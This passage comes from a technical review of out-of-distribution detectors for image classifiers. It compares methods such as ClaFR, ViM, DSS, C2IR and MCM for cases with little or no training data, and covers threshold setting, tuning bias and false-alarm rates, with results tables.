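On a ResNet-50, ClaFR had an average AUROC of 89.2% over five OOD datasets. Neco, which uses the principal subspace of the training features, was next best at 86.8%. Energy averaged 85.0% and ViM 83.6%. These averages are calculated from the results for each dataset, because several averages printed in the paper do not match their rows. The paper's Mahalanobis results are also suspect. The AUROC is 36.9% on SUN and 85.7% on Places, although both datasets consist of scene photographs and every other detector's results on the two are within about six points of each other.

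The next table compares AUROC on individual far-OOD datasets. The first four rows use ImageNet as the ID dataset.

| Network | OOD dataset | Energy | ClaFR | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Textures | 88.89 | 95.66 | 92.71 |
| ResNet-50 | iNaturalist | 94.17 | 95.37 | 84.61 |
| MobileNetV2 | Textures | 80.55 | 88.68 | 91.68 |
| MobileNetV2 | iNaturalist | 85.21 | 89.16 | 74.62 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 97.88 | 98.96 | 99.02 |
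| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 83.24 | 90.36 | 88.94 |

On Textures, ClaFR closes the whole gap between energy and ViM with ResNet-50 and 73% of it with MobileNetV2. On iNaturalist there is no gap to close, since ViM does worse than energy on both networks.

The ResNets in this test give ClaFR an advantage because Wang and colleagues trained them with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of each class together. MobileNetV2 had its standard weights. They tested no transformers. In ViT-B/16, every direction may affect the logits, so ClaFR could only drop the directions with weaker effects. The comparison also leaves out Mahalanobis++ and predates Anti-coh, which uses the same weights in a different way.

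### Averages stored in batch-normalization layers

ResNets and many other convolutional networks store some statistics from training in their batch-normalization layers. Such a layer standardizes each channel (one grid of activations) by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. During training, it computes both from each batch of images and keeps running averages of the mean and variance to use after training. Anyone who has the network therefore has an approximate mean and variance for each of these channels over the training set.

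Begon and Geurts (2021) built OOD scores from these values in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*. One of them, DSS, standardizes each channel of the test image with the stored mean and variance, then measures the channel's standard deviation *s* across the grid. It averages (*s* − 1)² over all channels, and a high average suggests an OOD image. The target of 1 is only approximate because the stored variance includes variation between images as well as within them.

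They also summed several scores, including DSS, softmax and the angle between the features and the predicted class's weights. To put the scores on a common scale without real images, they used each score's mean and standard deviation on random noise. The table shows average AUROC for three ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD images | Softmax | Softmax, temperature 1,000 | DSS | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
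| Gaussian noise | 89.3 | 83.2 | 99.9 | 97.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 91.9 | 93.1 | 96.5 | 97.8 |
| MNIST (digits) | 90.8 | 94.8 | 70.3 | 96.5 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 92.0 | 95.4 | 62.2 | 95.9 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 90.1 | 92.7 | 47.4 | 91.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet (objects) | 87.1 | 88.7 | 55.0 | 88.9 |

DSS detects noise and house numbers very well, but its performance is close to guessing on scenes and everyday objects. The combined score beats ordinary softmax on all six datasets, with the largest gain on noise and the smallest on scenes and objects. But much of that gain is possible without stored averages. Softmax at a temperature of 1,000, which ranks images roughly by how far the largest logit exceeds the average logit, comes within two points of the combined score or beats it on the last four datasets. The stored averages seem to make a large difference only on noise and house numbers.

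Mahalanobis relies on information about individual classes and about which channels vary together, and channel averages contain neither. Begon and Geurts did not compare their scores with a detector fitted to training features, so their results do not show how much of the far-OOD gap the averages close.

Chen, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples via Class-Conditional Impressions Reappearing*, recovered approximate class averages by generating artificial training images. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network assigned the image to a chosen class and its channel means and variances matched the stored ones. They made 2,500 such images for each CIFAR-10 class and recorded the average activations at every layer. Their detector, C2IR, measures how far a test image's activations are from the averages of its predicted class, giving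 more weight to the layers that responded most while the artificial images were generated.

On a ResNet-34, C2IR reached an AUROC of 98.8% on house numbers, compared with 95.6% for energy. A Mahalanobis detector that used real training images and some OOD images reached 99.1%, so C2IR closed about nine-tenths of the gap between energy and that detector. On CIFAR-100, whose images are near-OOD, C2IR reached 91.1%, compared with 86.6% for energy.

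Artificial images are a poor replacement for real ones in other detectors. When Chen and colleagues fitted three existing methods to the artificial images, the best had an AUROC of 94.2% on house numbers, lower than the energy method's, and the other two had 79.4% and 64.2%. The computation required also grows with the number of classes. At 2,500 images per class, ImageNet would need 2.5 million artificial images, each optimized separately. Chen and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10.

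Neither approach, as described, works on ViT or Swin. These backbones use layer normalization, which computes its mean and variance from the current image and stores no averages from training. This leaves users without a substitute for training data on ViT-B/16, where they would want one because Mahalanobis clearly outperformed network-only scores.

### A small or unlabelled sample

A sample of real ID images can supply all the same kinds of statistics as the training set, but with more error. A hospital might use past scans with confirmed diagnoses, as long as those scans resemble the developer's training scans. If the hospital's scanner produces different images, the statistics will describe the hospital's data rather than the network's training set.

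On an ordinary ResNet-50, nearest neighbours worked about as well with 1% of ImageNet as with all of it. Sun and colleagues found the same on a network trained with a contrastive loss. The best FPR@95 was similar with 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the images. They tested ten values of *k* from 1 to 5,000, and *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) also describes the experiment. But even 1% of ImageNet is about 13 images for each of 1,000 classes, which may be more than a user has.

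Other detectors have a minimum sample size because of how they use the features. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the minimums are:

- **Mahalanobis with class means:** 3,048 images. Subtracting 1,000 class means uses up 1,000 degrees of freedom, and the covariance matrix needs 2,048 more to have an inverse.
- **Mahalanobis with one overall mean:** 2,049 images.
- **ViM:** 1,000 images, one for each principal direction.

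With fewer images, the engineer would have to simplify the covariance matrix or keep fewer directions. Meeting these minimums only makes the formulas computable, and good detection probably takes many more images.

A user with unlabelled images can also extract features with a large public model instead of the classifier. Barkley and colleagues did this with DINOv3, which learned from images without class labels, and compared two detectors that need no labels. One is Mahalanobis with a single mean and covariance matrix. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features, which takes about two minutes on one graphics processor. The diffusion model estimates *g*(*z*), the gradient of the log density of the training features, and ReSCOPED computes

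*T*(*z*) = ‖*g*(*z*)‖² / κ(*z*)

where κ is minus the sum of the derivatives of each component of *g* with respect to its own feature. If the *d* features follow a standard Gaussian distribution, *g*(*z*) = −*z* and κ = *d*, so *T* = ‖*z*‖²/*d*, which is close to 1 for a typical image. ReSCOPED compares *T* with the values for the training images and flags those that are unusually high or low. An all-zero feature vector has *T* = 0 in this example, so ReSCOPED would flag it, whereas Mahalanobis would treat it as highly typical. Barkley and colleagues did not test blank images, so it is unclear whether this advantage holds in practice.

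The size of the encoder mattered more than the choice of detector. The table shows average near-OOD AUROC with ImageNet-200 as the ID dataset.

| DINOv3 encoder | Mahalanobis, one mean | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 70.7 | 61.4 |
| Base | 79.7 | 83.4 |
| Large | 88.7 | 88.2 |

With the large encoder, the simpler detector does as well as the diffusion-based one, so a user would gain little from training a diffusion model. However, both detectors used the whole unlabelled training set, so the results show that labels may be unnecessary but don't show how many images a detector needs.

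They also don't measure the far-OOD gap. The ImageNet-200 tests include only near-OOD images. On CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis with the large encoder had an AUROC of 98.3% against house numbers, but the encoder has no class logits, so a network-only score can't be computed for comparison.

### Class names in a vision-language model

If the user has no ID images, the names of the classes can take the place of the class means. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors of length 1 in the same space. A detector called MCM converts a short phrase containing each class name into a text vector *r*ₖ and compares it with the image vector *z*:

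*S*(*x*) = maxₖ exp(*z* · *r*ₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z* · *r*ⱼ / τ)

This is maximum softmax probability with similarities in place of logits, where τ is a temperature. The text vectors approximate the class centres but give no information about how widely the images of each class spread.

Text vectors are also imperfect class centres, because CLIP's image and text vectors occupy different parts of the space. In *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) proved that if labelled images were available, the best vector for each class under the usual training loss would be a weighted combination of image vectors. A text vector that lies partly outside the space spanned by the image vectors cannot match it. If the part inside that space has length *a*, the squared distance between the text vector and the best vector is at least 2(1 − *a*), which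 is 0.4 for *a* = 0.8.

The theorem has little bearing on detection, though, because the part of a text vector that is perpendicular to every image vector adds nothing to its similarity with those images. The bound also falls to zero once the image vectors span the whole space, which is likely with thousands of images and only 512 dimensions, as in CLIP's ViT-B/16. If text vectors make detection worse, it must be because they point in the wrong direction within the image space, which the bound does not measure.

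Hu and colleagues correct the class vectors using unlabelled images that arrive during testing. Their method builds on NegLabel, which adds 10,000 words unrelated to the ID classes and scores an image by the share of probability that goes to the ID names. The vectors for the names and words start as text vectors. If an image's NegLabel score is at least 0.95, the method adjusts the ID vectors to fit CLIP's own predictions for that image. If the score is at most 0.05, it adjusts the vectors for the unrelated words instead. It changes nothing for scores in between. It then scores the image with the current vectors.

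The table gives AUROC on the OpenOOD benchmark for ImageNet-1K.

| Detector | Information used | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Class names | 60.1 | 84.8 |
| NegLabel | Class names and unrelated words | 75.2 | 94.9 |
| Hu and colleagues | The same, plus unlabelled test images | 85.8 | 97.7 |

Learning from the test images raised AUROC by 10.6 points on near-OOD and by 2.8 points on far-OOD, where AUROC was already high. The error rate, one minus the AUROC, fell more on far-OOD (55%) than on near-OOD (43%).

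Most of the far-OOD improvement over MCM came from the unrelated words, which require no images. With ID names alone, learning from the test images raised average AUROC over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures only from 90.8% to 92.1%, and lowered it on Places by 1.7 points. The full method did better partly because it also learned from the OOD images in the test stream, which an ordinary post-hoc detector never does. Changing the order of the images made little difference, but Hu and colleagues did not vary the share of OOD images. The method would have far less to learn from if these were rare, as with a camera that records one unfamiliar object a month.

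In their comparison on the same four datasets, ViM scores 87.8%, nearest neighbours 91.0% and energy 91.5% among the methods that require training or fine-tuning. MCM, at 90.8%, is about level with nearest neighbours and ahead of ViM. ViM and nearest neighbours use training statistics but did not beat energy, so in this comparison there was no lost advantage for class names to make up. The table does not include Mahalanobis++, however.

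Class names are useful only if CLIP has learned to match them to images. It may do this well for dog breeds but not at all for a factory's part numbers or a rare diagnosis. For classes like these, a few confirmed images are likely to be a better starting point.

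## Tuning a detector and setting its threshold

Even a network-only detector needs some ID images, because engineers usually set its threshold so that it accepts 95% of them. Many detectors also have settings to tune, and the choice of tuning images can change how the two families compare.

### Setting the threshold

The engineer runs a sample of in-distribution images through the detector and sets the threshold at the fifth percentile of their scores. With 100 images, this is the fifth-lowest score. The detector flags any image that scores below the threshold as out-of-distribution.

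The sample should contain images that the network was not trained on. Networks tend to be more confident on their training images, so a threshold based on those would flag more than 5% of new ID images. The problem is even clearer with nearest neighbours, because a stored training image is at distance zero from itself. A user therefore doesn't need the training set for this step, but the sample has to resemble the ID images that the detector will be used on.

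The acceptance rate also depends on which images happen to be in the sample. For *n* images, its standard error is about

√(0.95 × 0.05 / *n*)

or 2.2 percentage points for 100 images and 0.7 for 1,000. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, give the exact distribution. If the threshold is the *j*th-lowest of *n* scores, the share of new ID images that the detector flags follows a Beta distribution with parameters *j* and *n* + 1 − *j*. They checked this on 53 samples of 10,000 house-number images each, and the results matched the formula closely.

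The table applies the formula to two sample sizes. The last column gives a more cautious threshold, which keeps false alarms at or below 5% of ID images with at least 95% confidence.

| ID images in the sample | Usual threshold | ID images flagged (95% range) | Cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5th-lowest score | 1.6% to 9.9% | 2nd-lowest score |
| 1,000 | 50th-lowest score | 3.7% to 6.4% | 39th-lowest score |

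The cautious threshold flags about 2% of ID images on average with the smaller sample and 3.9% with the larger one. A cautious user with a small sample therefore accepts more OOD images. The formula holds for any score, so both families of detectors need the same number of images.

Novello and colleagues applied a similar correction to AUROC on three OpenOOD benchmarks, at 99% confidence. It usually lowered AUROC by one to two points. On far-OOD images with CIFAR-100, ViM's AUROC fell from 82.1% to 80.7% and that of maximum softmax probability fell from 77.6% to 76.0%, so the gap between them barely changed.

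Some users would rather balance the two kinds of error than fix the acceptance rate at 95%. Balancing them normally requires OOD images, but *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) substituted held-out ID images that the network had misclassified. In all its tests, the resulting threshold was stricter than the best threshold for real OOD images.

This substitute only makes sense for scores that differ between correctly classified and misclassified ID images. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well three detectors separate the two groups. The average AUROC was 84.8% for softmax, 63.2% for nearest neighbours and 50.0% for GRAM. Since 50% is chance level, misclassified images can't help set a threshold for GRAM.

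### Settings that need tuning

Some detectors in both families have settings to tune, such as the percentile in ASH and SCALE, *k* in nearest neighbours and the subspace size in ViM. Softmax, energy and Mahalanobis need no tuning.

Kim and colleagues tried seven percentiles for SCALE but 80 combinations of percentile and correction strength for Anti-coh. For SCALE, tuning selected the 85th percentile on all three networks whose features are never negative. On six of the other seven networks, it selected the 65th or the 95th percentile, the lowest and highest values in the search range. A percentile that works on a ResNet-50 is therefore a poor guide to choosing one for a transformer.

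A single setting can greatly affect a detector's performance. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of choosing *k* for a nearest-neighbour detector on a ResNet-50. AUROC on iNaturalist was 63.8% when they chose *k* using images of random noise and 86.0% when they used photographs from held-out classes.

Settings can also change which images appear hard to detect. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) found that red ink annotations were easier to detect than purple or black ones at most of a network's layers, but the difference disappeared with some settings.

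Zhang and colleagues tune detectors in OpenOOD v1.5 by choosing the setting with the best AUROC on validation images. For ImageNet-1K, these are 5,000 held-out ID images and 1,763 images held out from OpenImage-O, a far-OOD dataset also used for testing. For the CIFAR benchmarks, the OOD validation set is 1,000 images from Tiny ImageNet, a near-OOD dataset.

Researchers have long suspected that a detector's performance depends on the images used to tune it. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) tuned its detector on one OOD dataset and tested it on others. Mondal and colleagues found that changing the tuning dataset in OpenOOD can change the ranking of the detectors.

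### Tuning without OOD images

Mondal and colleagues designed a way to tune a detector using only the network's training set. They treat some of the known classes as if they were OOD:

1. Remove a random group of classes from the training set and train a new copy of the network on the rest.
2. Repeat this with other random groups, and with groups of different sizes. For ImageNet-1K, they removed between 50 and 300 classes and used five random groups of each size.
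3. For each group size, search for the detector settings that give the best average AUROC when the copies have to separate their own classes from the removed ones.
4. Choose a group size by testing these settings on fresh samples of the same images, then use the settings that go with it on the original network.

They tested ReAct, ASH, nearest neighbours, VRA and PLF, which reshapes the features with a function made of straight segments. They compared their procedure with two simpler ones that also need no real OOD images. One tunes on images of random noise, and the other on ID images altered slightly to increase the network's classification loss. The table gives average AUROC over the five OOD datasets for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

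| Detector | Number of settings | Random noise | Altered ID images | Removed classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 87.2 | 85.0 | 86.6 |
| ASH | 1 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1 | 71.4 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| VRA | 3 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 85.2 |
| PLF | 7 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 86.4 |

Removing classes improved the two detectors that have several settings by about two points over the better of the simpler procedures, but gave no such gain for the other three detectors. The CIFAR results are similar for VRA and PLF, where the new procedure had the highest AUROC in 10 of 12 comparisons for each detector. According to the paper's text, the new procedure also gave the best PLF result on all five datasets for this ResNet-50, but the paper's table shows it doing so on only three.

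The number of removed classes made little difference on the ResNet-50. Average AUROC varied by less than 0.6 points for four of the detectors and by 2.2 points for PLF.

The procedure uses no OOD images, but it needs the whole labelled training set and enough computing power to train many networks. A user who chose a network-only detector because they didn't have the training data can't run it. The developer could run it, and would then only need to send the user the chosen settings.

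Without the developer's help, the user could tune the detector on altered ID images, which requires only the network and some labelled ID images. For ASH, this worked as well as removing classes. Mondal and colleagues did not test SCALE or any transformer, so it is unclear whether the result extends to them.

### Does OpenOOD's tuning favour some detectors?

A detector tuned on OpenImage-O may have an advantage on far-OOD images over one with nothing to tune. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Mondal and colleagues test this directly, but Mondal and colleagues give some evidence by replacing OpenOOD's tuning with their own, which uses no OOD images. The table shows how AUROC changed.

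| Detector | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | +0.63 | −1.42 | +0.06 | −1.03 |
| ASH | −0.43 | −1.21 | +0.05 | −0.48 |
| Nearest neighbours | +0.02 | −1.67 | +0.38 | −0.25 |
| VRA | +0.10 | −0.97 | −2.46 | −3.04 |
| PLF | +0.46 | −3.27 | +1.26 | −3.37 |

Far-OOD AUROC fell in all ten cases, while near-OOD AUROC rose in eight. On the CIFAR benchmarks, where OpenOOD tunes on near images, near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC each fell in six of ten cases. This suggests that tuning on OpenImage-O raises far-OOD results. Part of the difference may instead come from the new procedure, since the removed ImageNet classes are similar to the remaining ones and so favour settings that suit near-OOD images.

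Any advantage from tuning goes to detectors with settings, in both families, over those without, such as softmax, energy and Mahalanobis. This advantage also looks too small to explain activation shaping's lead on ImageNet. ASH leads ViM by 3.1 points on far-OOD with ImageNet-1K, and would still lead by 2.6 points with the new tuning if ViM's result stayed the same. On ImageNet-200, its lead would shrink from 2.6 points to 1.4.

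### False alarms in use

A detector with good benchmark results can still produce mostly false alarms, because OOD images are often rare. Suppose a system receives 10,000 images, of which 1% are OOD, and its detector accepts 95% of ID images with an FPR@95 of 20%. The detector flags 495 ID images and 80 OOD images, so about 86% of its alarms are false.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
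| OOD images | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| ID images | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The detector catches 80 of the 100 OOD images, but only 80 of its 575 alarms, or about 14%, are correct. Even if a better score let it catch every OOD image at this threshold, only 100 of its 595 alarms, or 17%, would be correct. To reduce the false alarms, the user has to accept a larger share of ID images, which usually means missing more OOD images.

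The share of correct alarms also depends on how common OOD images are, which a user rarely knows in advance. If 10% of the images were OOD, 64% of the alarms would be correct, but fewer than 2% would be correct if only 0.1% of the images were OOD.

Error in the threshold also affects the number of false alarms. If the user had set the threshold with only 100 ID images, there could plausibly be anywhere from about 160 to 980 false alarms. With 1,000 images, the range would be about 370 to 640.

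A person who checks softmax's false alarms may catch classification mistakes, because softmax tends to flag ID images that the classifier labels wrongly. GRAM is no more likely to flag misclassified ID images than correctly classified ones.

An FPR@95 of 20% may also be optimistic. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class. On photographs of cars, which should be easy to reject, softmax had an AUROC of 48.2% and energy 51.6%, about what guessing would give, with FPR@95 values of 100% and 99.5%. At an FPR@95 of 100%, the detector in the example would raise the same 495 false alarms and catch no out-of-distribution images. Shah did not test Mahalanobis or nearest neighbours, so the study does not show whether training statistics would have helped.

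### Comparing the two families fairly

An engineer who can obtain both kinds of detector can compare them in five steps:

1. **Use the network that will go into service, with its exact weights.** In the study by Krumpl and colleagues, the pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. SCALE had the best average rank over their 56 networks, but its results varied widely from one network to another.
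2. **Give every detector the same ID images.** These should not come from the training set. Use one part of the sample for tuning and thresholds and the rest for testing.
3. **Tune all the detectors on the same OOD images, or leave them all at their published settings.** If there is tuning, keep those OOD images out of the test and note how many combinations each detector tried.
4. **Report near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, with a figure for each dataset.** The type of OOD image explained 34% of the variation in the same study, and a single dataset such as Textures can produce most of an average gain.
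5. **Add black, white, grey and single-colour images.** Some detectors that do well on photographs accept all of these.
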